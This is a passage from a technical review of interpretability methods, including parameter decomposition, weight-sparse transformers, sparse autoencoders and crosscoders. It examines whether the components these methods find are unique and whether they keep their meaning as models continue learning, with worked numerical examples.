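Part of this advantage follows from the design, because sparse features determine when the components run, and such features tend to respond to recognisable kinds of text. A high score may therefore reflect the features more than the weights. Cao and colleagues also set up the adversarial method themselves, on models deeper than the one it was designed on. They found that its penalty for using too many components was often either too weak or too strong, so better settings might narrow the gap.

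Editing the weights is a better test of the components. For each of 50 features of the matrix's output, Cao and colleagues removed the components that seemed to affect it most, then measured the ratio of the change in that feature to the change in the others. On Qwen-3-8B, this ratio was 6.7 times as high as when they removed random components, while the adversarial method's components did no better than random ones. But the ratio was only 0.053, so most of the change was still in other features.

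The activation-supported method also drops the first of Braun and colleagues' three requirements, that the components add up to the weights. Cao and colleagues left out the penalty that enforces this, as well as the test with random removals, because both had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. The components may therefore leave part of the matrix unexplained. They may also include things the matrix doesn't contain, and subtracting those from the weights would add their negatives.

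The researchers then decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components, using two billion tokens and four graphics processors. Each token used an average of 32 components per matrix, or about 2,300 in total. For the adversarial method, they gave the network that predicts importance eight layers of width 2,048. A network of that size has about 400 million weights, more than three times as many as GPT-2 small.

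They used this larger decomposition to study how the network completes sentences like the one about Anna and Ben. They found components that respond to repeated names and pass information to an inhibition head. Removing one query component and one key component from that head greatly reduced its attention to the repeated name. But some components were less specific than expected. One responded to the token after any name, although the task depends on the token after one particular name.

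### Networks with few weights

Researchers can also avoid decomposition by training a transformer with nearly all its weights forced to zero, hoping that a person can understand the rest one by one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on two such models in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. One was trained on Python code, with about 99% of its weights at zero, and the other on simple stories, with about 98% at zero. For comparison, they used a dense version of the story model, without forced zeros, and Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model.

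The researchers removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it didn't, and measured what share of the increase in loss each restoration recovered. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it recovers 0.0009 where the rule applies and 0.0002 elsewhere, the shares are 90% and 20%. A rule passed if it applied to no more than half of the tokens, the first share was at least 75%, and the second was at most 25%.

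| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Stories, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Stories, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only non-zero weights in the MLP blocks. The dense models' results fit the case for decomposition, since hardly any of their individual weights had a reliable description. Sparse training helps a great deal, but by the strictest measure about 85% of the non-zero weights remain unexplained even in the code model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count the zeros as interpretable, so they conclude that most weights in the sparse models have an explanation. That greatly inflates the total, because the zeros do nothing and the open question is what the non-zero weights do.

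The percentages also depend on which language model writes the rules. Using a different one changed the percentages by up to about 30 points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The rules rarely depend on more than two or three neighbouring tokens, so some weights may have a clear role that the rules can't express. Even a successful rule only describes when a weight matters, without explaining what it does.

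Single weights can still show more detail than neurons. One neuron in the code model responded mostly to numbers, and its nine non-zero input weights corresponded to separate rules, including some for numbers with one, two or three digits. But researchers have to train a new model with sparse weights to do this, because they can't read an existing dense model this way. The sparse model keeps only some of an ordinary model's ability to predict text.

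### Weights that keep changing

All six papers study weights that have stopped changing, and none reports applying its method to a model that goes on learning. A continual learner's weights would drift away from the components' sum with every new task. Cao and colleagues suggest using their method to identify which mechanisms change when someone fine-tunes a model, but they leave this to future work. Decomposing the model separately before and after fine-tuning wouldn't be enough, since two runs can give different results even when the weights are the same.

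## Is a decomposition unique?

Two decompositions of the same model can differ and both be correct, because many sets of components add up to the same weights. Accurate reconstruction therefore can't show that a system has one particular set. Sparsity can sometimes narrow the choice to a single set, but only if the tasks are varied enough.

In a shared dictionary, a task's weights are L s, the dictionary times the task's code. Let R be any invertible table of numbers, which means that another table, R⁻¹, undoes its effect. Then

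L s = (L R)(R⁻¹ s)

so L R is also a dictionary, and R⁻¹ s is the task's code in it. The weights are exactly the same. Some choices of R only reorder or rescale the directions, which is harmless, but most of them mix the directions together.

The earlier example used a dictionary with the directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) for three tasks. Suppose someone replaces (1, 0, 1) with the sum of the two, (1, 1, 2).

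| Task | Weights | Code with (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) | Code with (1, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 2) | (2, 0) | (2, −2) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

Both dictionaries rebuild all three tasks perfectly, each with four non-zero entries. But an inspector would name different components depending on the dictionary, and would reach opposite conclusions about sharing. With the original dictionary, task 2 shares a direction with task 3 but has nothing in common with task 1, and with the replacement it is the other way around.

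Ablation doesn't settle which dictionary is right, because each one correctly predicts the effect of removing its own directions. Removing the original direction (1, 0, 1) from task 3 leaves the weights (0, 1, 1), and removing the replacement direction (1, 1, 2) leaves nothing. The inspector can look up the dictionary that a learner such as ELLA stores, but an ordinary network stores only the weights.

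### When sparse codes determine the dictionary

A fourth task with the weights (1, 0, 1) breaks the tie. It needs one entry in the original dictionary and two in the replacement, which brings the original's total to five and the replacement's to six. But a dictionary with the directions (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 2) also needs only five. A fifth task with the weights (0, 3, 3) would rule out this third dictionary, because the original would then need six entries and each of the others seven. Sparsity identifies the original dictionary only when enough tasks use each of its directions alone.

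Methods such as GO-MTL penalise the sizes of the numbers in the codes instead of counting the non-zero ones. With every direction scaled to length one, the sizes for the first three tasks add up to about 7.1 in the original dictionary and 11.6 in the replacement. A method with this penalty would therefore choose the original even without a fourth task. But the three skills behave identically with either dictionary, so the preference comes from the penalty.

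Mathematicians have found general conditions under which only one sparse dictionary fits, apart from the order, sign and scale of its directions. Suppose each task uses *k* directions. A standard set of conditions is:

1. **Independent directions.** In any set of 2*k* directions, none is a combination of the others. Otherwise a task could have two sparse codes in the same dictionary. If two codes with *k* entries each gave the same weights, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2*k* directions that adds up to zero.

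2. **Enough combinations.** Every possible set of *k* directions appears in more than *k* tasks.

3. **No special relationships between codes.** For example, tasks don't always use two directions in the same proportion.

With ten directions and three per task, there are 120 possible sets, so these conditions require at least 480 tasks. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and far fewer tasks can be enough if the codes vary at random. But if every task that used the dog detector also used the counter, we could not separate the two from these tasks. At best, we could find the plane that contains both directions.

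These conditions also assume that a sparse dictionary exists, and they don't guarantee that a learner will find it. GO-MTL added some false components to its codes even on artificial tasks built from a known dictionary of the right size.

Methods that split a single network's weights into components involve a similar choice. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the three requirements for these components can conflict. The researcher decides how much each requirement matters, and the method finds the components with the lowest overall loss. A researcher who prioritized the requirements differently could get different components from the same network.

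### Identifying modules from combinations

Deep networks make the problem harder because adding weights doesn't add outputs. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, asked when a learner can still recover the modules behind its tasks. They studied a "teacher" network that produces the examples and a "student" that learns from them. For each task, the teacher's first-layer weights are

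z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + …

where each Θ is a module, a full table of weights for the layer, and the numbers z are the task's sparse code. The student has the same design, but it sees only inputs and outputs, never the codes.

Schug and colleagues proved that the student can identify the modules, up to a linear transformation, under three conditions. One is that every module appears in at least one training task. Another is that the tasks connect the modules, so that no group appears only in isolation from the rest. If modules 1 and 2 only appeared together, and so did modules 3 and 4, the student might order its units one way for the first pair and another way for the second. It would then fail on a task that combined modules 1 and 3.

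The remaining condition is that the student isn't too large compared with the teacher. A student with more modules than training tasks could give each task its own module and learn nothing about what the tasks share. Mendez and Eaton's learner came close to this, finishing with about 19 modules for 20 photograph tasks.

The student needs to see only some of the combinations. The number it needs grows in proportion to the number of modules, while the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. The proof assumes unlimited data and a student that makes no errors. In experiments with limited data, Schug and colleagues found that modular networks could learn to handle new combinations, while the non-modular networks they tested did not.

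But "up to a linear transformation" means the theorem leaves R undetermined. Suppose the teacher has one module for pushing boxes and another for jumping over them. The student's modules could be "push plus jump" and "push minus jump". Half their sum is pushing and half their difference is jumping, so the student could handle any combination of the two. An inspector who examined its modules one at a time would find neither skill on its own. Success on new combinations is therefore good evidence that a learner has found the right subspace, but not that its modules match the real parts of the tasks.

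Building a network from modules doesn't ensure that it finds even the right subspace. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which modular networks failed to use their modules well, and proposes a learning rule that aligns the modules with the parts of the task. In the paper's theoretical model, the number of examples an ordinary network needs grows exponentially with the number of ways the input can vary, but a suitably structured modular network avoids this growth on a modular task.

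### What singular value decomposition fixes

Singular value decomposition, the calculation behind principal component analysis, avoids the ambiguity by taking the strongest direction first and keeping the directions at right angles. Everyone who runs it on the same weights gets the same directions, apart from their signs, unless two directions capture equal amounts of the variation.

Without subtracting the average, the directions for the three tasks above are about (0.55, 0.24, 0.80) and (0.60, −0.78, −0.18). The first captures 88% of the squared length. Neither is in the original dictionary or the replacement, and all six entries in the codes are non-zero. Adding the fourth task shifts the first direction to about (0.58, 0.21, 0.79), although that task needs nothing the other three lack. The directions therefore depend on which tasks are in the collection and how large their weights are,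 and there is no reason to expect any direction to match a meaningful part of a skill.

The subspace is a firmer result than the individual directions, because every version of this dictionary has the same subspace. The original couldn't produce the weights (1, 0, 0), so no other version can either. The theorem behind the Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis is also about a subspace, and doesn't identify individual directions within it.

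### Dictionaries of different sizes

Sparsity guides which features a sparse autoencoder learns, but researchers set the number of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether this number matters. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to split further. They trained eight autoencoders, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 small.

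One way to test whether a smaller autoencoder's features are complete is to add features from a larger one and measure how well the smaller one then rebuilds the activations. If the error falls, the smaller autoencoder lacked that information. If the error rises, it probably had the information already, and the added feature duplicates it. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the next smaller one, including a feature that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding all the unmatched features reduced the smaller autoencoder's error by almost 10%.

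A larger dictionary can also add features that contain nothing new. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. With six features, an autoencoder can use one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square needs two active features. With nine, it can have a feature for every combination, and a blue square needs only one. Similarly, in the three-task example, adding (1, 1, 2) to the original dictionary as a third direction would reduce the number of non-zero entries in the codes from four to three, although the new direction is the sum of the other two.

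Leask and colleagues found signs of such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder to rebuild the 49,152 feature directions of a larger one from 2,304 more basic directions. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

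This is good evidence that many features can be split further, but not that the parts are the network's real units. The parts captured only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. They also came from another sparse autoencoder, which could have combined simpler parts for the same reason.

Some properties may not correspond to a single direction. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work in which GPT-2's features for the days of the week formed a cycle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points around a circle. Autoencoders with more features divided the circle into shorter arcs, one per feature, and had slightly lower loss. The number of features would then reflect the size of the dictionary rather than the number of properties the network represents.

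They also worked out when such shapes would crowd out rarer properties. Suppose the *i*-th most common property appears with a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^(1+α), and giving a property *n* features reduces its loss in proportion to 1/*n*^β. If β is smaller than α, the number of properties that an autoencoder with N features finds grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, an autoencoder with ten times as many features would find only about 6.3 times as many properties. In one simulation, where only the most common property could absorb many features, an autoencoder with 100 million features found just 3 million properties. The researchers don't know whether real autoencoders behave this way. When the points in their experiments also varied in distance from the centre, the autoencoders did not divide up the shape, and extra features soon stopped helping.

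### Different random starts

Autoencoders of the same size can also learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched features one-to-one between autoencoders to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings paired it with the same feature and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each.

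Two autoencoders trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. Two trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia from different random starts, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Leask and colleagues had found much better agreement, with 94% of features closely matched between autoencoders of the same size. The difference probably comes from the kind of autoencoder and its size. Leask and colleagues penalized the total size of the code, while Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active for each token. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained with that penalty agreed more than TopK ones. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and when more features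 were active, and rose with longer training.

A feature with a convincing description may not reappear in another run. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description correctly predicted whether it was active about 87% of the time. The feature matched to it in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to something else. Features that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average, but any single run probably misses some interpretable features.

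Several 2026 papers help explain the disagreement. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording. In artificial data with known properties, some properties filled a subspace of several dimensions. The autoencoders found the same subspace each time but divided it into different directions, as the change-of-basis argument predicts.

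Two runs can have few matching features and still represent much of the same information, which makes their disagreement less worrying. But the features that vary between runs may matter more together than individually, as interchangeable neurons do.

*PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve physics equations, and trained three sparse autoencoders on each. The average cosine between their matched features was only about 0.35. However, a measure of the localisation of causal effects stayed stable across networks trained from different random starts. An inspector might therefore learn how concentrated a computation is without being able to identify its parts reliably.

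*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across runs with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. An inspector may not need many runs to tell which features are likely to reappear. In the same paper, ranking features by six statistics from a single run placed a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time, compared with 61% when ranking them by how often they were active.

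These percentages depend on the definition of agreement. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three measures: the average similarity between each feature and its closest match, the share of features whose closest match has a cosine above 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose's stricter test. Only the stricter test prevents two features from having the same closest match.

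Greater agreement between runs wouldn't prove that the features are real either, because it may only reflect a bias built into the method. The calculation that produces eigenfaces, for example, gives the same patterns every time, but those patterns played no part in making the photographs. Disagreement between runs is still a reason to doubt that a feature is a basic unit of the network.

### When several decompositions are good enough

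Leask and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders can be useful without finding one true set of features, as do Paulo and Belrose. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the question. When they used single features to predict properties such as a text's language or a review's sentiment, the effect of dictionary size varied between data sets. Paulo and Belrose describe an autoencoder's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a full list of what the model uses.

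That is enough if the inspector can check the conclusion against the system's behaviour. Suppose one dictionary has separate features for dogs and collars, while another has a feature for dogs with collars and one for dogs without. Either could lead an inspector to suspect that the system relies on collars to count dogs. The inspector could test this suspicion with photographs of dogs without collars, whichever dictionary it came from. The choice of basis also doesn't matter for conclusions that hold in every basis, such as that a new task needs weights outside the current subspace.

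A single decomposition isn't enough if the conclusion depends on having a complete list of features. An inspector who finds no collar feature can't conclude that the system ignores collars, because another run or a larger dictionary might contain one. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. Current autoencoders can't support such a guarantee because so many features appear in only one run. An inspector also can't use a single decomposition to count the components two skills share, since different decompositions of the same weights give different counts in the three-task example.

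## Do components keep their meaning as learning continues?

Suppose a learner's dictionary contains the direction (1, 0, 1), and learning a new task moves it to (1, 0.2, 1). The weights for an old task with the code (2, 0) then change from (2, 0, 2) to (2, 0.4, 2). The code itself stays the same, so an inspector who watches only the codes sees no change. Any label given to the direction before the new task may now be wrong.

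ELLA updates its directions but keeps the old codes, so an old skill can change while its code stays the same. Freezing the components prevents this, but even a frozen component can get a new role, as when PICLE puts an old module behind new early layers. Share recalculates both the directions and the codes after every task, so all the numbers may look different while the adapter they rebuild is almost the same. An inspector who compared only the codes could therefore miss a change in ELLA or wrongly infer one in Share. Multiplying the directions by the codes and comparing the resulting weights would expose both mistakes, but it would show only whether a skill had changed, not what its components now do.

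Limiting changes in a network's activations makes labels more reliable, but can make learning harder. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained image networks and recurrent networks on sequences of tasks and tracked their activations on a fixed set of inputs. The activations kept drifting, though the broad arrangement of the classes persisted. The amount of drift depended on how the learner protected old knowledge. Keeping the network's representation close to an old one during replay reduced the drift, but the network then learned later tasks less well.

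Researchers can also freeze the dictionary they use for inspection while the network keeps learning. *From Weights to Features* (2026) keeps a sparse autoencoder of the original language model and measures each feature's drift as the average size of the change in its activation. If a feature's activations on two sentences go from 3 and 5 to 4 and 4, its drift is 1, although its average activation hasn't changed. *SAE-FD* (2026) separates changes in the direction of the list of feature activations from changes in their sizes. A list that goes from (3, 4) to (6, 8) keeps its direction while both activations double. However, a fixed dictionary may have no feature for something the model learns later. It can also make an old property seem lost when the model has only moved it to a new direction.

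### Forgetting as a change in features

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, explain forgetting through changes to individual features. They treat a layer's activation as a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by how strongly its property is present in the input. Later layers must read each property back out of that sum. A skill can fail because the layer represents a feature less clearly, or because the feature's representation has changed and later layers still read it in the old way.

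They measure how clearly a layer represents feature *i* by its allocated capacity:

(φᵢ · φᵢ)² / [(φᵢ · φ₁)² + (φᵢ · φ₂)² + …]

where φᵢ is the feature's vector and the sum includes every feature in the layer. Suppose "dog" has the vector (1, 0) across two neurons and "collar" has (0, 1). They don't overlap, so each has a capacity of 1. If learning rotates "dog" to (0.8, 0.6), its capacity falls to about 0.74. If it also fades to half its length, (0.4, 0.3), its capacity falls to 0.41.

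If the feature only fades, from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0), its capacity stays at 1 because no other feature overlaps with it. But a later layer that multiplies the activation by (1, 0) to detect dogs now gets half the signal. Masip and colleagues call this readout misalignment, and retraining the later layer can correct it.

In this example, a later layer can recover the lost capacity, although they say it can't. After "dog" rotates to (0.8, 0.6), a layer that multiplies the activation by (1.25, 0) still detects dogs exactly and ignores collars. Overlap is harder to undo when a layer has more features than neurons, as in superposition. Even then, the overlap may do little harm to strong features. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) found the largest losses in features that were both weak and heavily overlapped, while well-established features held up better in the same crowded space.

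### A model with known features

To see when learning disturbs a feature, Masip and colleagues studied a simplified network in which they knew all the features. It adds up the feature vectors and multiplies the result by a readout vector w to get its answer. When the network trains on task B, the average change in a feature vector at each step is

−η × (average of error × feature's activation) × w

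where η is the step size and the error is the network's answer minus the correct one. Suppose η is 0.1, the average in brackets is 0.5, and task B's readout is (0, 1). A feature from task A then moves from (1, 0) to (1, −0.05), even if it has nothing to do with task B.

If an old feature is never active during task B, the average in brackets is zero and the feature stays where it is, unless training uses weight decay. This common training rule shrinks all weights slightly at every step, so unused features fade. According to the theory, old features are most at risk when they are active during the new task but point to the opposite answer. Features that are active but irrelevant are also at risk, because nothing in the new task rewards the network for keeping them clear.

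The researchers tested this with 80 features, 20 neurons and five tasks in sequence. The table shows their forgetting score for the original readout and for a new one trained to read the old task from the changed features. A score of 1 means total loss.

| Features active in both tasks | Role of those features in the new task | Original readout | New readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Same | 0.21 | Near 0 |
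| Half | Halfway between same and opposite | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| All | Opposite | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| All | Irrelevant | 0.36 | – |

When no features were active in both tasks, forgetting was close to zero, as predicted. But irrelevant features did slightly worse than features with the opposite role, so the theory was not exactly right about the worst case. The top row is the most useful for an inspector because the features there were intact. They were about 44% longer because the new task had reinforced them, so the original readout received too strong a signal. A drop in the score therefore doesn't show that a component has lost its meaning.

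Using more readouts per task increased forgetting, because each readout can pull features in another direction. Adding layers also increased forgetting, even though the layers were linear and so did not let the network compute anything new. These deeper networks lost most of their features' capacity when every task used all the features. They kept much more of it when the tasks used separate features, but some forgetting remained, apparently because the features had grown stronger.

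The explanation, which Masip and colleagues offer as a conjecture, is that a feature in a deep network depends on every layer before it. These layers must work together to keep the feature's direction, but any one of them can weaken the feature. If each of three layers passes on 80% of the signal, only 51% is left. Their formula covers only networks with a single layer of features.

### Reading a table of neurons, images and time

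In an ordinary network nobody knows the features in advance, so researchers have to find them and then recognise them in later snapshots. In *Examining Changes in Internal Representations of Continual Learning Models Through Tensor Decomposition*, Aswani, Guesmi and colleagues (2023) tried to do this with tensor component analysis. They showed the same images to many snapshots of a network and arranged the activations in a three-dimensional table by neuron, image and snapshot. The method rebuilds this table as a sum of components, each made from three lists.

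Suppose a component has the lists (2, 0) for two neurons, (1, 0) for a dog and a truck, and (0, 1, 1) for three snapshots. Each entry in the table is the product of one number from each list, so the component describes the first neuron starting to respond to the dog at the second snapshot, with an activation of 2 × 1 × 1 = 2.

Aswani and colleagues studied learners that protect the weights most important to each task, so they hoped to find groups of neurons that specialised in one task. Some components picked out a single class or the period of a single task. Many others mixed several classes and periods, and the researchers thought it would be naive to give them a meaning. They concluded that the method had not clearly revealed specialised neurons. A similar analysis of the images that most excite each filter gave smoother results, but these were also hard to interpret.

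In one comparison, the components from two networks had a similarity of 0.58, just below the 0.6 minimum that earlier users of the method had suggested. One network had trained with stored examples and the other without, so the networks may really have differed. The reconstruction errors were 0.82 and 0.85. If these are relative to the size of the data, as is usual, the components left most of the activity unexplained.

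Tensor component analysis also handles rotation poorly, because each component keeps the same neurons in every snapshot and only its strength can vary. A feature that moves to other neurons has to appear as one component fading and another growing.

### One set of features for several checkpoints

A crosscoder allows a feature to have a different direction in each checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the network from one point in training. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method in what they called a preliminary note. The crosscoder takes the activations of all the checkpoints on the same input and calculates a single sparse code h from them. It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activation from that code with a separate set of directions:

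rebuilt activation at checkpoint *c* = h₁d₁(*c*) + h₂d₂(*c*) + …

Feature 1 has the same activation h₁ for every checkpoint, but its direction d₁ can change in angle and length between checkpoints. In the basic version, training minimises the total reconstruction error plus a penalty on each feature's activation multiplied by the sum of its lengths across all checkpoints. If a feature doesn't help reconstruct a checkpoint, its length there should shrink to zero.

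For two checkpoints, the usual measure of change is the relative decoder norm:

length at the later checkpoint / (length at the earlier one + length at the later one)

A score near 1 suggests that the feature is new, a score near 0 that it has been lost, and a score near 0.5 that both checkpoints have it. A feature whose length grows from 1 to 3 scores 0.75. But the score compares only lengths, not directions. A feature that goes from (3, 4) to (4, −3) has a length of 5 both times and scores 0.5, although the two directions are at right angles. If later layers still read the old direction, the feature no longer has the same effect on them.

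Masip and colleagues used a crosscoder to test their account on a small Vision Transformer. The network learned five pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, starting with dogs and trucks. Each pair had its own final classifier. For each pair, the researchers tracked the five features that best predicted the right class and that the classifier relied on most.

As accuracy on the old tasks fell, the important features became shorter and matched their classifiers less well, but their overlap barely increased. The researchers then built new classifiers from the features' current directions, keeping each feature's original importance. This should have restored accuracy if misalignment were the only problem, but it did so only for the first task. They concluded that fading, the shortening of the features, was the main cause of forgetting.

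That conclusion is less certain than the measurements because, according to the paper, a feature that fades without overlapping others can still be read. The rebuilt classifiers may also have been too crude. Training new classifiers on the old images would test more directly what information remained. The result also depended on the set-up, with features fading less and overlapping more when all the tasks shared one classifier.

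The feature that mattered most for telling dogs from trucks seemed to respond to the background. Other important features responded to things such as asphalt and grass. All the features the researchers followed stayed active during later tasks, but what they predicted changed considerably. A label such as "grass" might therefore still describe what activates a feature after that feature has stopped helping the network recognise dogs.

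The researchers trained the crosscoder once, after the last task, on images from all five tasks. A strict continual learner would no longer have those images. After a sixth task, the researchers would need to train another crosscoder, and as with sparse autoencoders, a new run might find different features. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, describes an alternative that starts with a dictionary trained on the original model and fine-tunes it along with the model. Each feature then has a known starting point, though its old label still needs checking.

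### Features that emerge and merge in pretraining

The most detailed record of how features change comes from language model pretraining. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on sets of two or three checkpoints from models with about a billion weights. They studied how the models learned to make verbs agree with their subjects. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) also uses crosscoders to follow features through pretraining.

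A feature's length doesn't show whether the model uses it for a given task. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated how much switching off each feature would weaken the model's preference for the right verb, then divided the effect at each checkpoint by the feature's total across checkpoints. A feature with effects of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 at three checkpoints would score 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The table shows four features from Pythia-1B, and its columns give the amount of text the model had read.

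| What activates the feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for grammatical groups tended to replace features for particular words and endings. The model's accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens and then stayed level, but new features kept appearing. An inspector therefore can't rely on steady accuracy as a sign that old feature labels are still correct.

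BLOOM-1B was trained on many languages. Early in training, several of its features served only one language, such as one that detected the main verb in English. By the last checkpoint, the ten most important features for each language overlapped more, especially among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Bayazit and colleagues describe this as single-language features merging into shared ones. The features Hindi shared with the other languages were mostly for punctuation and brackets.

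The greater overlap is good evidence that the languages came to share more features, but it doesn't show that any particular features merged. An English feature could have faded while a separate multilingual one grew. Some of the multilingual features were also there from the start. A feature for words meaning "boss" in five languages scored 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28, so it mattered about as much at the first checkpoint as later.

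The researchers labelled the features by hand from the text that activated them most, and they acknowledge that this is partly subjective. They used gradients to estimate the effects of removing features, rather than removing them and measuring the effects. Pretraining also differs from continual learning because the model doesn't stop training on one kind of text and move to the next.

### False novelties and false matches

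A crosscoder can report a new feature that isn't new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this to the penalty on the features' lengths. Suppose a feature with an activation of 1 adds 0.2 to the earlier model's activation and 1 to the later model's. The crosscoder chooses each length *d* to minimise

(true contribution − *d*)² + 0.4*d*

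The best decoder lengths are 0 for the earlier model and 0.8 for the later one. The relative decoder norm is then 1, so the feature looks completely new, although the earlier model had it at a fifth of its later strength.

The same penalty can also split one feature in two. A shared feature with a length of 5 in each model adds 5 + 5 = 10 to the penalty for each unit of activation. Two separate features, one for the earlier model only and one for the later model only, also add 10 together if each has a length of 5. Because the penalty is equal, it doesn't push the crosscoder toward the shared version, and an inspector may then report that one feature disappeared and another emerged. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind with identical directions.

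They introduced a check called latent scaling. It finds the multiple of a supposedly new feature that best fits the earlier model's activations and divides it by the best multiple for the later model. A result near 0 supports the claim that the feature is new, and a result near 1 means that both models have it equally. In the example above, the result is 0.2. Repeating the calculation on the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild reveals features that the penalty shrank to zero, and repeating it on the part that it did rebuild reveals features that other features duplicate.

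The researchers compared the ordinary and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder assigned only to the chat model failed the check. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of features active instead of penalising length. This removes the pressure to shrink features and discourages splitting one feature into two, since both would count toward the limit. Most of the new crosscoder's chat-only features passed, and later work such as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has adopted BatchTopK for this reason.

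Minder and colleagues tested whether these features mattered by adding them to the ordinary model's activations and running the result through the rest of the chat model. Near the start of an answer, the half of the features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the other half closed 6%. For the standard crosscoder, the features with the highest norms closed no more of the gap than the rest.

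The features included ones for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several reasons for refusing a request. But over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder could not rebuild held at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the features did. An inspector with only the list of new features would therefore miss much of what had changed. Such lists can also be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tended to be active more often and to respond to several unrelated things.

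No current check settles whether a feature is truly new. A crosscoder gives all the checkpoints the same code, so if an old feature starts responding to different inputs, the crosscoder may represent it as a new one. Minder and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a changed old feature from a new one.

The shared code can also produce false matches. If two properties nearly always occur together in the data, a crosscoder may use one feature for the first property in the earlier model and for the second in the later one. Comparing the feature's directions would reveal a change but not its cause. A more informative test would be to switch the feature off in each checkpoint separately and see whether the same skill gets worse, preferably on inputs that have only one of the properties.

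### Changes that an ordinary crosscoder misses

Learning a new task may change a network's activations only slightly, and an ordinary crosscoder then tends to represent all the features as shared. Suppose an activation is (10, 0) in the model before the task and (10, 0.1) in the model after it. Ignoring the change adds 0.01 to the squared error, while failing to reconstruct the large shared part would add about 100 for each model. The crosscoder therefore uses its limited number of active features on what the models have in common, even if the small change has a large effect on behaviour.

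Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a loss term that measures how well the features rebuild the difference between the two activations, here (0, 0.1). They reserved 20% of the features for shared properties and excluded them from the new term. They also had each model answer 100,000 prompts and ran all the answers through both models, so that the training text contained more of the behaviour that differed.

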